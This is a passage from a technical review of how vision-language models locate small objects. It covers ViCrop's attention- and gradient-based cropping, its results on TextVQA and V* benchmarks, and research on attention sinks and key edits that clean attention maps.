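Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LOCUS*, present contrary evidence. They took the V* questions about an attribute of a single object and separately asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write a box around that object. By this measure, localization was worse on the questions the model had answered incorrectly. Accuracy rose with the IoU between the written and true boxes, and was lowest where the written box missed the object completely. Qwen3-VL-4B showed much the same relationship.

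They also blacked out everything in the V* images except the targets, which they did not enlarge or otherwise change. Accuracy rose from 79.6% to 85.9%, so some of the errors must have come from the surroundings. The black background shows the model where to look, but it also removes objects the model could confuse with the target, so the gain doesn't come only from finding the target more easily.

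These findings can both be true. Wu and colleagues looked only at failures and compared two places in the same image, while Tao and colleagues compared failures with successes. Wrong answers can come with worse boxes on average even if attention in those cases is still stronger on the true target. What the findings imply about localization depends on whether attention and written boxes measure the same ability.

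A model may know roughly where something is and still write a poor box, because it has to turn the position into exact numbers. Tao and colleagues tested this step almost in isolation by showing Qwen2.5-VL-7B an image together with a crop from it and asking where the crop came from. All the crops covered less than 5% of the image, and the model's boxes had an average IoU of only 0.16.

The same position error also lowers IoU much more for small targets. If a box is the right size but 30 pixels too far right and 30 pixels too low, its IoU is 0.14 for a sign of 60 by 60 pixels and 0.82 for an object of 600 by 600. A crop with a generous margin would contain the target in both cases.

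A model can recognize an object without being able to give its position. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) shuffled all the visual tokens before they entered the language model. LLaVA-1.5's score for writing bounding boxes fell from 35.3% to 1.9%, while its score for naming the objects in the image rose from 58.1% to 62.4%. InternVL3.5 also lost almost all its ability to write boxes but kept nearly all its ability to name objects.

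They also found that naming an object and writing its box rely on largely different attention heads, but that writing the box also depends on the naming heads. The model seems to identify the object first and then work out its extent. They excluded extremely small objects, so this order may not hold for the targets in V*. If it does, it offers another explanation of what Tao and colleagues observed. A target too blurred to recognize would lead to both a wrong answer and a bad box, even if the model had looked in the right place.

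A model's attention is still related to the boxes it writes. *Self-Improving Small Object Grounding in LVLMs* (2026) describes a small predictor that estimates how good a model's written box is from its attention patterns alone. The estimates were good enough to pick the best of several boxes for a small object. But the share of attention inside the true box doesn't closely track accuracy. When Tao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to find objects from written descriptions, its accuracy on V* rose from 79.6% to 83.8%, while that share fell.

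Written boxes are poor, but they can guide a crop better than attention does. Hu and colleagues tested both on five sets of questions about documents, charts and other text-rich images, with 98 tokens per view and no extra training. Cropping around the written box, with a margin as wide as the box on every side, gave average accuracies of 50.2%, 57.5% and 61.3% for the three sizes of Qwen3-VL. The attention-based method of Zhang and colleagues gave 41.3%, 50.8% and 53.5%. Part of the difference may come from how each method sizes its crop and from which layer supplies the attention.

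## Cropping by the model's own attention and gradients

Zhang and colleagues turned their measurements of attention into an automatic cropping method, ViCrop. Their oracle crops depended on boxes that people had drawn. ViCrop gets its boxes from the model's internal signals instead, in four steps:

1. Compute an importance map, which gives every patch of the image a number.
2. Find the box in which the map is most concentrated.
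3. Cut this box out of the original photograph and resize it to the model's input resolution.
4. Ask the question again, with the crop's visual tokens added to those of the full image.

ViCrop comes in three versions, which differ only in how they compute the map. They go by the names rel-att, grad-att and pure-grad.

### Three importance maps

Rel-att sets M(p) equal to the relative attention R(p), which is the attention that patch p receives for the question divided by the attention it receives for the general description.

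The attention measurements gave a map for every layer, but cropping requires a single map, so Zhang and colleagues chose one layer per model using a small held-out sample of TextVQA questions. They kept that layer for all other benchmarks. For LLaVA-1.5 they chose layer 14, near the middle of the language model's 32 layers. Computing the map takes two forward passes (runs of the model from input to output), one with the question and one with the description.

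Grad-att replaces the second forward pass with a gradient. As before, v is the logarithm of the probability of the model's preferred first answer token. If sₕ(t) is the attention weight that head h gives to visual token t from the position where the answer begins, the weighted version is

s̃(t) = average over heads of sₕ(t) · max(0, ∂v/∂sₕ(t))

A token scores highly only if it receives attention and extra attention to it would make the model more certain. In LLaVA-1.5 these values already form the map. For a model with a condensing connector, the same formula turns the connector's weights c(t, p) into c̃(t, p), and the map is

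M(p) = Σₜ s̃(t) · c̃(t, p)

Suppose one head gives a patch of sky an attention weight of 0.30, a car 0.20 and a sign 0.10, and the corresponding gradients are 0.01, −0.40 and 0.50. Multiplying each weight by its gradient and setting negative results to 0 gives 0.003 for the sky, 0 for the car and 0.05 for the sign. The sign has the highest value in the map even though it receives the least attention of the three.

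Zhang and colleagues discard negative gradients because these often mark distracting parts of the image. This is reasonable when the model's preferred answer is right, but when it is wrong, the evidence against it may also have a negative gradient. The formula would then erase the patch that the crop should contain.

The map for grad-att takes one forward pass and one backward pass, which is the computation that produces the gradients.

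Pure-grad ignores attention and takes the gradient with respect to the image itself. At each pixel it combines the gradients for the three color channels into one number:

G = √[(∂v/∂red)² + (∂v/∂green)² + (∂v/∂blue)²]

This method also takes one forward and one backward pass, but the backward pass has to continue through the vision encoder to the pixels. Its advantage is that it works with models that have no attention weights.

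Raw pixel gradients are sometimes large in areas of constant color, such as blue sky. To remove these gradients, Zhang and colleagues run a 3-by-3 high-pass filter over the photograph to keep only rapid changes in brightness or color, then a median filter to remove isolated specks. They set G to zero wherever the filtered image falls below its median value, then average G over each patch.

The edge filter improves accuracy, especially for the map built from pixel gradients. Two of these maps come from the group's 2023 work on BLIP-2, where Zhang and colleagues called them att-CROP (gradient-weighted attention, averaged over all layers) and grad-CROP (pixel gradients), and used the edge filter for both. BLIP-2 scored 25.91% on TextVQA without a crop. Grad-CROP raised this to 29.86% with the filter but only to 26.20% without it, so nearly all of its gain depended on the filter. For att-CROP,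 removing the filter lowered the score from 34.26% to 32.36%.

They suggest that a tiny change in a constant region can strongly affect the model's output by creating an edge where there was none. However, text is also full of edges, so on a text benchmark the filter may have helped just by favoring places with writing. Cropping with the edge filter alone would have tested this.

### From a map to a box

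ViCrop chooses a box by sliding square windows over the image. Their sides are 1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 and 2 times the model's input resolution, measured in pixels of the original image. This gives 336 to 672 pixels for LLaVA-1.5 and 224 to 448 for InstructBLIP.

For each window size, ViCrop keeps the position where the map values inside the window have the largest sum. It then picks the size whose sum exceeds the average sum of its neighbors by the most, where the neighbors are the same window moved one step left, right, up or down. Picking the largest sum would favor the largest windows, because no map value is negative.

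The following map has 5 by 5 patches, and a sign covers the four with the highest values.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The best window of 2 by 2 patches covers C3 to D4 and has a sum of 6 + 5 + 5 + 4 = 20. Moving it up or left gives 14, and moving it down or right gives 11, so its neighbors average 12.5. The same calculation for four window sizes gives:

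| Window | Best sum | Average of neighbors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 by 1 | 6 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 by 2 | 20 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 by 3 | 27 | 23 | 4 |
| 4 by 4 | 34 | 34 | 0 |

The algorithm chooses the 2-by-2 window, which fits the sign exactly. The smallest window covers only part of the sign, so neighboring windows also have high values. The largest window contains the whole sign in every position, so moving it does not change its value.

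The rule works less well when a target is much smaller than the smallest window. In a 2246 by 1582 pixel photograph, each patch in LLaVA-1.5's grid covers about 94 by 66 pixels, so a 60 by 60 pixel sign could fit inside one patch. The smallest window is roughly four patches wide and five high, so it usually still contains the sign after moving one step. The choice of size then depends mostly on noise in the map.

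The 2023 methods instead kept the 30 patches with the highest values out of 256, joined those that touched (including diagonally), and drew a box around the group with the largest sum. The box could be as small as a single patch, whereas the sliding windows always leave a margin around a very small target.

The window sizes also limit how much a crop can enlarge a detail. An average TextVQA photograph measures 954 by 818 pixels, so LLaVA-1.5's smallest window covers about 14% of it. A word that fills 0.5% of the photograph covers about 3 patches in the first pass and about 20 when the model sees a crop of that size. The oracle crop is the smallest square around the answer, so a word four times as wide as it is high would fill a quarter of the crop, or 144 patches.

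### Adding the crop to the full image

ViCrop resizes the chosen window to the model's input resolution, encodes it, and adds its visual tokens to those of the full image, so LLaVA-1.5 receives 1,152 visual tokens instead of 576. Zhang and colleagues keep the full image because some questions depend on the whole scene, such as where an object is or how many there are. The language model accepts a sequence of tokens, so it needs no change to take the extra ones.

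Not every model handles the longer sequence well. In the 2023 experiments, one version of BLIP-2 used OPT, a language model not trained to follow instructions. Cropping with att-CROP raised this version's TextVQA score from 23.93% to 26.77%, but lowered its score on VQAv2, a large set of general questions about everyday photographs, from 51.22% to 47.68%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that OPT handles inputs of unfamiliar length poorly. The version with an instruction-trained language model improved slightly on VQAv2, from 63.43% to 63.97%.

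### Very large images in blocks

Shrinking a photograph from the V* benchmark to the model's input size can make the target disappear. For this benchmark, Zhang and colleagues therefore cut each photograph into non-overlapping, roughly square blocks smaller than 1024 by 1024 pixels, compute an importance map for each block, and join the maps. As before, sliding windows then search the joined map, and the model receives the full image and a single crop.

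A photograph of 2246 by 1582 pixels could be cut into six blocks of about 749 by 791. After LLaVA-1.5 shrinks the block, the 60-by-60-pixel sign would measure about 27 by 25 pixels and cover 3.5 patches of the map, compared with 9 by 13 pixels and 0.6 patches when the model processes the whole photograph at once. This takes more computation, since rel-att needs two forward passes for each block, or twelve for this photograph.

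Joining the maps also creates a problem, because a high value in one block doesn't necessarily mean as much as the same value in another. Attention weights within a block have a fixed total, so even a block that contains only sky has places with more attention than the rest.

### Results

Zhang and colleagues tested ViCrop on LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, each with a 7-billion-parameter language model. Both models date from 2023, so the scores are out of date, but the differences between methods are still informative. The benchmarks were TextVQA, V*, POPE, DocVQA (questions about scanned documents), AOKVQA (questions that need outside knowledge), GQA and VQAv2. Accuracy is in percent.

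| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5, no crop | with rel-att | with grad-att | with pure-grad | InstructBLIP, no crop | with rel-att | with grad-att | with pure-grad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 47.80 | 55.17 | 56.06 | 51.67 | 33.48 | 45.44 | 45.71 | 42.23 |
| V* | 42.41 | 62.30 | 57.07 | 46.07 | 35.60 | 42.41 | 37.70 | 37.17 |
| POPE | 85.27 | 87.25 | 87.03 | 86.06 | 84.89 | 86.64 | 86.99 | 86.84 |
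| DocVQA | 15.97 | 19.63 | 19.84 | 17.70 | 9.20 | 9.95 | 10.81 | 8.99 |
| AOKVQA | 59.01 | 60.66 | 59.94 | 59.92 | 60.06 | 61.28 | 61.77 | 61.60 |
| GQA | 60.48 | 60.97 | 60.98 | 60.54 | 49.41 | 49.75 | 50.33 | 50.08 |
| VQAv2 | 75.57 | 76.51 | 76.06 | 75.94 | 76.25 | 76.84 | 76.08 | 76.71 |

Rel-att raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 7.4 points on TextVQA and by 19.9 points on V*, which is 38 more correct answers out of 191. Grad-att did slightly better than rel-att on TextVQA and worse on V*, while pure-grad raised accuracy the least on both. On AOKVQA, GQA and VQAv2, where most of the objects are large, all the changes were between −0.2 and +1.7 points.

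Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that ViCrop improves the reading of small details without harming anything else. But the photographs in these general benchmarks measure only about 580 by 480 pixels, so even LLaVA-1.5's smallest window covers about 40% of one. Because the crop keeps that much of the scene, these benchmarks are a weak test of whether cropping does harm.

Oracle crops, which use hand-drawn boxes, show how much rel-att could still improve. Averaged over the three size groups of TextVQA, they raised LLaVA-1.5's score by about 17 points and InstructBLIP's by about 28. Rel-att achieved a little under half of that gain for each model. The comparison is approximate because the oracle test used only the 4,370 questions with a single clear location. Some of the shortfall must come from boxes that missed the answer, and some from looser boxes that enlarged it less.

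Higher input resolution reduces the benefit but doesn't remove it. Rel-att raised the score of LLaVA-NeXT, a 2024 successor of LLaVA-1.5 that accepts larger images, from 65.17% to 68.65% on TextVQA and from 58.11% to 61.78% on V*. It also raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 59.8% to 63.95% when the prompt included a transcript of the text in the photograph.

### Another team's results, and a random crop

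*Head-Aware Visual Cropping* (Xie, Pan and Zhang, 2026) ran ViCrop on the same two models as a baseline for its own method. It confirmed the gains for LLaVA-1.5 on TextVQA, where the score rose from 46.88% to 54.84% with rel-att and 56.15% with grad-att. InstructBLIP improved by only 5.4 points with rel-att, less than half the original gain.

Xie and colleagues got much weaker results on V*. Rel-att raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy only from 42.93% to 47.64%, and InstructBLIP's fell slightly, from 37.69% to 37.17%. Zhang and colleagues also report 47.64% for LLaVA-1.5 without blocks, so Xie and colleagues probably didn't use blocks either.

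They also tested randomly placed crops, a control missing from the oracle experiment. On TextVQA, these gave 45.95% accuracy, compared with 46.36% without cropping. Extra visual tokens therefore don't raise accuracy by themselves, and the gain depends on which part of the image is cropped.

### What the blocks contribute

Zhang and colleagues also ran ViCrop on V* with and without blocks.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5, no blocks | LLaVA-1.5, blocks | InstructBLIP, no blocks | InstructBLIP, blocks |
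|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crop | 42.41 | – | 35.60 | – |
| Rel-att | 47.64 | 62.30 | 38.74 | 42.41 |
| Grad-att | 49.74 | 57.07 | 42.41 | 37.70 |
| Pure-grad | 45.03 | 46.07 | 42.41 | 37.17 |

About three quarters of rel-att's gain for LLaVA-1.5 depended on the blocks. They change only the map that guides the crop, and the model still answers from the full image and one crop. The additional 14.7 points must therefore come from better crop boxes.

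This limits the claim that models attend to the right place. On TextVQA, attention from a single pass over the whole photograph was good enough to guide a useful crop. On V*, where the photographs are larger and the targets smaller, it often wasn't, and the model first had to process every block of the photograph at higher resolution. This makes the method partly a search of the image, although it treats all the blocks alike.

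For InstructBLIP, the blocks lowered grad-att by 4.7 points and pure-grad by 5.2. For each block, both methods use the gradient of the model's preferred answer, which is a guess when the block doesn't contain the target. This could explain the loss, but the same problem should have affected LLaVA-1.5, which improved.

### Why InstructBLIP gained less on V*

Rel-att raised InstructBLIP's score on V* by 6.8 points and LLaVA-1.5's by 19.9. Zhang and colleagues attribute InstructBLIP's smaller gains to its training, which adjusted only the connector and left the language model unchanged. In their view, a language model that never adapted to visual tokens can't make good use of the extra tokens a crop adds.

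Their TextVQA results don't fit this explanation well. InstructBLIP gained 12.0 points from rel-att, more than LLaVA-1.5's 7.4. InstructBLIP also gained the most of any model from the oracle crop, 48 points on small text, and it received that crop in the same way. The language model can evidently use the extra tokens when the crop contains the answer.

Poor localization is at least as plausible an explanation. InstructBLIP's 16-by-16 grid gives a coarse map of a large photograph, and its connector spreads information from each patch over several tokens. Measuring how often the crop contained the target would help decide between these explanations.

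### Comparison with external tools

Separate vision models can also guide a crop, in place of the model's own attention. Zhang and colleagues built three such methods, each of which uses CLIP to select the region that best fits the question.

- The CLIP version repeatedly trims a tenth of the image from the left, right, top or bottom, whichever leaves the best match. It does this 20 times and keeps the best crop along the way.
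- The YOLO version uses a fast object detector to propose boxes around everyday objects, and CLIP picks one.
- The SAM version uses Segment Anything, a model that outlines every object and part of an object in an image. CLIP then picks one of the resulting boxes.

The table gives accuracy on TextVQA in percent, and the time needed to find the crop on a graphics processor in seconds.

| Source of the crop | LLaVA-1.5, accuracy | InstructBLIP, accuracy | LLaVA-1.5, time | InstructBLIP, time |
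|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crop | 47.80 | 33.48 | – | – |
| CLIP | 48.55 | 39.61 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| YOLO | 48.84 | 36.49 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| SAM | 49.42 | 39.23 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Rel-att | 55.17 | 45.44 | 1.16 | 0.28 |
| Grad-att | 56.06 | 45.71 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Pure-grad | 51.67 | 42.23 | 2.36 | 0.60 |

All three internal methods beat all three external ones, but TextVQA is a hard test for the external tools. YOLO detects a fixed list of object types that doesn't include lines of text. CLIP learned from captions, which don't resemble questions such as "what is the speed limit?" A text detector would have been a stronger competitor.

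Results in the 2023 paper hint that attention has less of an advantage on details other than text. On its 109 questions about small details, most of which don't involve text, BLIP-2 scored 33.94% without a crop, 34.77% with att-CROP and 36.61% with the CLIP crop. The last two scores differ by only about two questions, but att-CROP gained less than a point here, compared with 8 points on TextVQA.

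The comparison also included SEAL, a system trained specifically for visual search. SEAL scored 75.30% on V*, higher than LLaVA-1.5 with rel-att, but only 36.30% on TextVQA, where it scored lower.

### Time and memory

Finding the crop with rel-att takes about as long as generating five to seven tokens of the answer. The delay doesn't grow with the length of the answer, because all three methods use only the position where the answer begins. On a CPU, the delay for LLaVA-1.5 is 11 to 30 seconds, depending on the method. Grad-att is slightly faster than rel-att on LLaVA-1.5, and pure-grad takes about twice as long as either. The visual tokens from the crop also add computation when the model answers.

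Access to the attention weights is a greater obstacle in practice. *FOCUS* points out that the best versions of ViCrop need the full attention weights and, for grad-att, gradients. FlashAttention, a widely used way of computing attention faster and with less memory, never produces the full weights, so a system that uses it would have to switch to slower code to compute the map. Users also can't run ViCrop on commercial models such as GPT-4o because they can't access the models' internals.

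### The choice of layer and window size

To test whether the choice of layer matters, Zhang and colleagues averaged the maps of all layers instead of using a single layer. On TextVQA, this raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 55.17% to 55.45% with rel-att and from 56.06% to 56.26% with grad-att. InstructBLIP lost 1.0 points with rel-att and 0.7 with grad-att. According to the paper's text, grad-att loses about 3.5 points, but no change in its table is close to that. The table is more likely to be right, because its single-layer scores match the main results and its differences are calculated correctly.

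They conclude that averaging is reasonable when there is no data for selecting a layer. But on a newer model, choosing a single layer badly can remove nearly all of the benefit.

*InCue* tests the official ViCrop code with relative attention on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, limited to 576 tokens for the full image and at most 576 more for the crop. The code specifies a layer only for the 3-billion-parameter version, and scaling that layer's position to the larger version gives layer 17 of 28. With this layer and the official crop windows, which start at 224 pixels, average accuracy over V*, HR-Bench 4K and a third benchmark of high-resolution photographs rose only from 53.7% to 54.7%. With the best layer and crop size for each benchmark, it reached 66.8%.

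That last figure is optimistic because it is the best of 29 to 42 settings tried on the test questions. But the same layer, 19, was best on all three benchmarks, so its advantage is unlikely to be luck. With the crop size held fixed, moving from layer 17 to layer 19 added 6 to 9 points on average.

The boxes show why. The next table gives the share of V* questions for which the crop contained the centers of all the targets.

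| Crop | Layer 17 | Layer 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Windows starting at 336 pixels | 13.6% | 59.7% |
| Windows starting at 672 pixels | 31.4% | 70.2% |
| Window half as wide and half as high as the image | 48.7% | 78.0% |

A randomly placed half-size window would contain the targets for 28.2% of the questions. The same model can therefore appear to find the target rarely or usually, depending on which of two nearby layers is examined. The best crop size also differed between the benchmarks, since a smaller window enlarges the target more but is less likely to contain it.

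When Qwen2.5-VL-7B could use up to 16,384 tokens for the full image, ViCrop no longer helped on V*. The model scored 79.1% without a crop and 78.0% with one, a difference of two questions. Other ways of choosing the crop still raised accuracy at this budget, in one case to 91.6%, so the problem was ViCrop's choice of region rather than cropping in general.

### Counting and relations

ViCrop selects a single region, and Zhang and colleagues found that it has particular difficulty with questions about counting and relations between objects. In V* questions about the relative position of two objects, for example, a crop around one object leaves out the other if they are far apart, so the model has to compare an enlarged object with one it sees only in the shrunken full image.

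The 2023 experiments had already shown the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues sorted the VQAv2 questions by their opening words and found that cropping helped BLIP-2 most with reading text and with attributes such as color and shape. It lowered accuracy on questions that began with "where is" or "how many", even though the model still received the tokens of the full image.

Zhang and colleagues tried skipping the crop for counting and location questions. With att-CROP, this raised BLIP-2's score on VQAv2 from 63.97% to 64.30%. Skipping the crop avoids making the answers to those questions worse, but it doesn't improve them. To improve them, they suggest extending ViCrop to several regions at once. They also noticed that the different versions of ViCrop tend to complement each other, and propose combining them, for example according to how uncertain the model is about each answer.

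## Errors in the attention map and methods that correct them

ViCrop crops the wrong part of the image when its importance map has its highest values away from the target. Xie and colleagues show an example in which LLaVA-1.5 is asked the color of a green scarf. It answers "yellow" both without a crop and with ViCrop's crop, which they attribute to a girl's yellow hat and clothes drawing the model's attention. Maps with several separate peaks are a particular problem because ViCrop selects a single box.

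Averaging over heads can also blur the map. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reports that most heads give the image little attention. Its method keeps only ten heads, chosen because they give the image a large share of their attention and concentrate it in a compact area.

Whether the crop contains the target also depends on which layer the attention map comes from. In Qwen2.5-VL, a shift of two layers was enough to change whether the crop usually contained the target. *Beyond Static Cropping* (2026) therefore chooses the layer adaptively instead of fixing it in advance.

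The most closely studied source of error is attention sinks, the tokens that draw a large weight whatever the question.

### Image tokens that act as sinks

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found that LLaVA-1.5 gave high attention to the same few irrelevant image tokens whether it was processing the word "knife" or "cup". These tokens had extreme values in two dimensions of their hidden state, the vector that each layer passes to the next. The special token at the start of every text, a well-known attention sink in language models, has extreme values in the same two dimensions. Removing the irrelevant image tokens barely affected the model's performance.

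A few sinks are enough to misplace a crop. Suppose four sinks share 66% of the attention on an image of 3,300 tokens, which is close to what happens in some layers of Qwen3-VL-8B. Each sink has about 16%. If the target covers ten tokens, and each receives 30 times the average attention, the target has only 9% in total. A window around any one of the sinks would therefore contain more attention than a window around the target.

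ViCrop's relative attention cancels out only the sinks that stay the same from one prompt to another. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), who are not the ViCrop team, measured how much the sinks change with the prompt. They replaced the V* questions with a generic prompt and compared the two sets of sinks. Of the sinks found in either set, 73% to 92% were in both.

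### What makes a token a sink

Zhang, Martin and colleagues studied ten models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL, Gemma-4 and Pixtral families. They counted an image token as a sink if it received at least 100 times the average attention and lay outside the target's box. In the worst-affected layer, sinks received 24% to 81% of the attention on the image in seven models and at most 12% in the other three.

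The language model seems to influence sinks more than the vision encoder does. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share an encoder but have different language models, and sinks held 2% of the image attention in the first and 24% in the second. Consistent with this, *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) finds that the tokens with unusually large activations in the vision encoder aren't the ones that draw high attention in the language model.

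Every one of these language models also has a text-sink, a text token that absorbs attention whatever its content. In Qwen3 it is the first token of the prompt. Zhang, Martin and colleagues suspected that image tokens become sinks by having similar keys to the text-sink. To test this, they measured the centered cosine:

cⱼ = (kⱼ − k̄) · (kₜ − k̄) / (‖kⱼ − k̄‖ ‖kₜ − k̄‖)

where kⱼ is the key of image token j, kₜ is the key of the text-sink, and k̄ is the average key of all the image tokens. The result is 1 if the two keys differ from the average in the same direction, and 0 if those directions are unrelated. Subtracting the average removes whatever all the image keys have in common.

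They compared this measure with five others by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sink scores higher than a randomly chosen image token that isn't a sink. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The table covers the seven models with substantial sinks.

| Feature used to detect sinks | Mean AUC | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Large hidden state | 0.801 | 0.250 |
| Small value vector | 0.720 | 0.080 |
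| Small key | 0.774 | 0.490 |
| Similar attention scores from all question tokens | 0.784 | 0.650 |
| Cosine with the text-sink's key | 0.990 | 0.940 |
| Centered cosine with the text-sink's key | 0.999 | 0.990 |

Only the centered cosine worked in all seven models. Even when the AUC is high, the highest-scoring tokens may not be sinks, because an image has thousands of tokens and only a few sinks. In the Qwen3-VL, InternVL and Pixtral models, the highest-scoring tokens were nearly always sinks, but in Gemma-4 other tokens often ranked above the sinks.

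Two interventions on 20 V* images suggest that a key's direction causes the attention its token receives. The researchers gave eight random image tokens the text-sink's key, and these tokens then took 91% to 97% of the attention on the image. Tokens given random keys of the same length took at most 9%. The researchers also removed the text-sink's direction from the keys of the existing sinks, and the sinks' share of attention fell to zero in three of the four models. In Pixtral it only halved, because all of Pixtral's image keys point away from the text-sink's key, and a key with no component in that direction still stands out from them.

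### Removing the sinks

The final version of the edit handles Pixtral as well. It moves a sink's key to the typical value for image tokens instead of to zero:

kⱼ ← kⱼ − (kⱼ · u − m) u

where u is the text-sink's key scaled to length 1, and m is the median of k · u over all the image tokens. The edit applies to every image token whose centered cosine exceeds 0.5. If more than 2% of the image tokens in a layer pass this threshold, the layer stays as it is, since the alignment then belongs to the image as a whole. Queries and values don't change.

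Suppose keys have two dimensions and u is (1, 0). A sink has the key (6, 2), and the median image token has 0.5 in the first dimension. The edit changes the sink's key to (0.5, 2). For a query of (1, 1), the dot product with the sink's key falls from 8 to 2.5. If we ignore the division by √d, the sink's weight relative to the other image tokens falls by a factor of e^5.5, or about 245.

In the four models with substantial sinks and ordinary attention (Qwen3-VL-8B and 4B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B), the freed attention went back to the text-sink, whose share of the question's attention rose by 10 to 21 percentage points. The target received no more attention than before, but it became easier to find on the map. Before the edit, the most-attended image token was never inside the target's box. Afterwards, it was inside the box in 16% (Pixtral) to 72% (InternVL3.5-8B) of images, averaged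 over layers.

The edited models gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99% of the questions, and accuracy changed by at most three points. The edits had little effect because the sinks' value vectors are very small. In the layer where sinks are strongest, they held 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but contributed only 3% to 16% of the size of the attention output. The title's phrase "borrowed, not seen" means that the sinks get their attention from the text-sink and that the model uses almost nothing from the sinks.

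This challenges an earlier remedy, in which Kang and colleagues treated the attention on sinks as surplus and redistributed it over the rest of the image. They reported better performance on several kinds of task. Zhang, Martin and colleagues tried redistribution on V* with two newer models. Attention on the target rose by up to 2.6 times in Qwen3-VL-8B and two to three times in InternVL3.5-8B, but accuracy stayed flat in both. Sinks cause errors in methods that use the map to choose a crop, but at least in these models, they don't seem to cause wrong answers by drawing attention away from the target.

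Ignoring every token with more than 100 times the average attention is simpler than editing keys, but it works less well. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it put the highest remaining attention value inside the target's box for 20% of the images, compared with 45% for the key edit. It made the results worse in the two InternVL models with few sinks, because about 85% of the tokens above the threshold were on the target.

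The key edit can reduce accuracy in small models. Qwen3-VL-2B lost 7 points on V* and 13 to 14 on HR-Bench because, in an early layer, the edit changed tokens that weren't sinks and created a new sink. Leaving the first quarter of the layers unedited solved the problem on V*. A cropping method can also avoid the problem by using the edited model only to compute the attention map and the original model to answer.

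### Why Gemma-4 is different

In most of Gemma-4's layers, a token can attend only to a sliding window of the tokens just before it. The image's roughly 1,080 tokens come between the text-sink at the start of the prompt and the question, so the question's tokens can't attend to the text-sink in these layers. A few image tokens seem to take over its role there.

To test this explanation, the researchers shrank the images to 261 tokens so that the whole prompt fit in the window. The image's share of the question's attention fell from 51–60% to 14–19%, and the text before the image received 37–49%. Shrinking the images also made them coarser, so the test changed two things at once.

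Gemma-4's sinks also affect its answers. Their value vectors are of ordinary size, and they supply most of the attention output in the layers where they appear. Editing the keys substantially changed the model's predictions in some cases and still didn't remove the sinks from the map. For Gemma-4, the team therefore left the keys unedited and took the map from the few layers without a sliding window, where image sinks are almost absent.

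### A second look when the model is uncertain

Zhang, Martin and colleagues used the cleaned map in a method that adds a crop while the model is reasoning. They call it a re-look, and it works as follows:

1. The model processes the image and question once with edited keys. The method averages the resulting attention maps from two layers near the middle of the language model, such as layers 18 and 21 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B.
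2. A window one third as wide and one third as high as the image slides over the map. The method keeps the position with the most attention and adds a margin of 20 pixels.
3. The original model, without edited keys, starts reasoning in text. At each step the method computes the entropy of the next-token probabilities, H = −Σ p ln p.
4. The first time H exceeds 1 nat, after at least 32 tokens of reasoning, the method inserts the crop as a second image, followed by the words "Looking at this region again,". The model then carries on reasoning.

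Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. The threshold of 1 nat lies between the entropy of an even choice between two tokens (0.69 nats) and that of an even choice among three (1.10 nats). Each question gets at most one crop, taken from the original photograph.

Middle layers suit this method because attention sinks are strongest in later layers. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the most-attended image token was never on the target at the layer where sinks peak, but at the model's best layer it was on the target for 80% of the images, even without the edit.

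The re-look raised the ten models' accuracy by an average of 4.3 points on V*, HR-Bench 4K, HR-Bench 8K and MME-RealWorld-Lite, a set of 1,919 questions on high-resolution photographs, diagrams, remote-sensing images and driving scenes. Accuracy rose in 39 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark. The mean gain was 5.0 points on V* and HR-Bench and 2.1 on MME-RealWorld-Lite. On V* and HR-Bench together, the crop corrected 1,997 wrong answers but turned 1,181 right ones wrong.

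To measure how much the key edit contributed, they repeated the runs with crops chosen from the raw map. They could do this for 28 combinations, since Gemma-4 never used the edit. The mean gain was 4.1 points with the cleaned map and 2.9 with the raw one. In the table, a crop counts as a hit if it contains the center of a target's box, and hits are a percentage of the V* questions that triggered a crop. Gains are in percentage points.

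| Model | Sinks' share of image attention | Hits, raw map | Hits, cleaned map | V* gain, raw | V* gain, cleaned | HR-Bench 8K gain, raw | HR-Bench 8K gain, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66% | 22% | 90% | +2.1 | +3.7 | +2.0 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 73% | 8% | 89% | −2.1 | +2.6 | +1.5 | +5.1 |
| Pixtral-12B | 76% | 13% | 38% | +4.2 | +7.3 | +0.6 | +3.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 24% | 80% | 88% | +7.3 | +8.9 | +7.8 | +7.0 |
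| Qwen3-VL-2B | 12% | 82% | 76% | +3.1 | +1.6 | +4.1 | +3.1 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 8% | 81% | 81% | +9.9 | +10.5 | +9.1 | +9.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 2% | 91% | 91% | +5.8 | +5.8 | +5.4 | +5.4 |

With Qwen3-VL-8B, the raw crop missed the target in 78% of the triggered cases and the cleaned crop in 10%. In the models with few sinks, cleaning made little difference to how often the crop hit the target. The raw map here is plain attention, so these figures don't show how much the key edit would improve on ViCrop's relative attention.

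The raw crops for Qwen3-VL-4B serve as a rough control because 92% of them missed the target on V*. Averaged over the four benchmarks, they lowered accuracy by about 0.1 points, while the cleaned crops raised it by 3.0. An extra image therefore doesn't help this model much unless it shows the right place.

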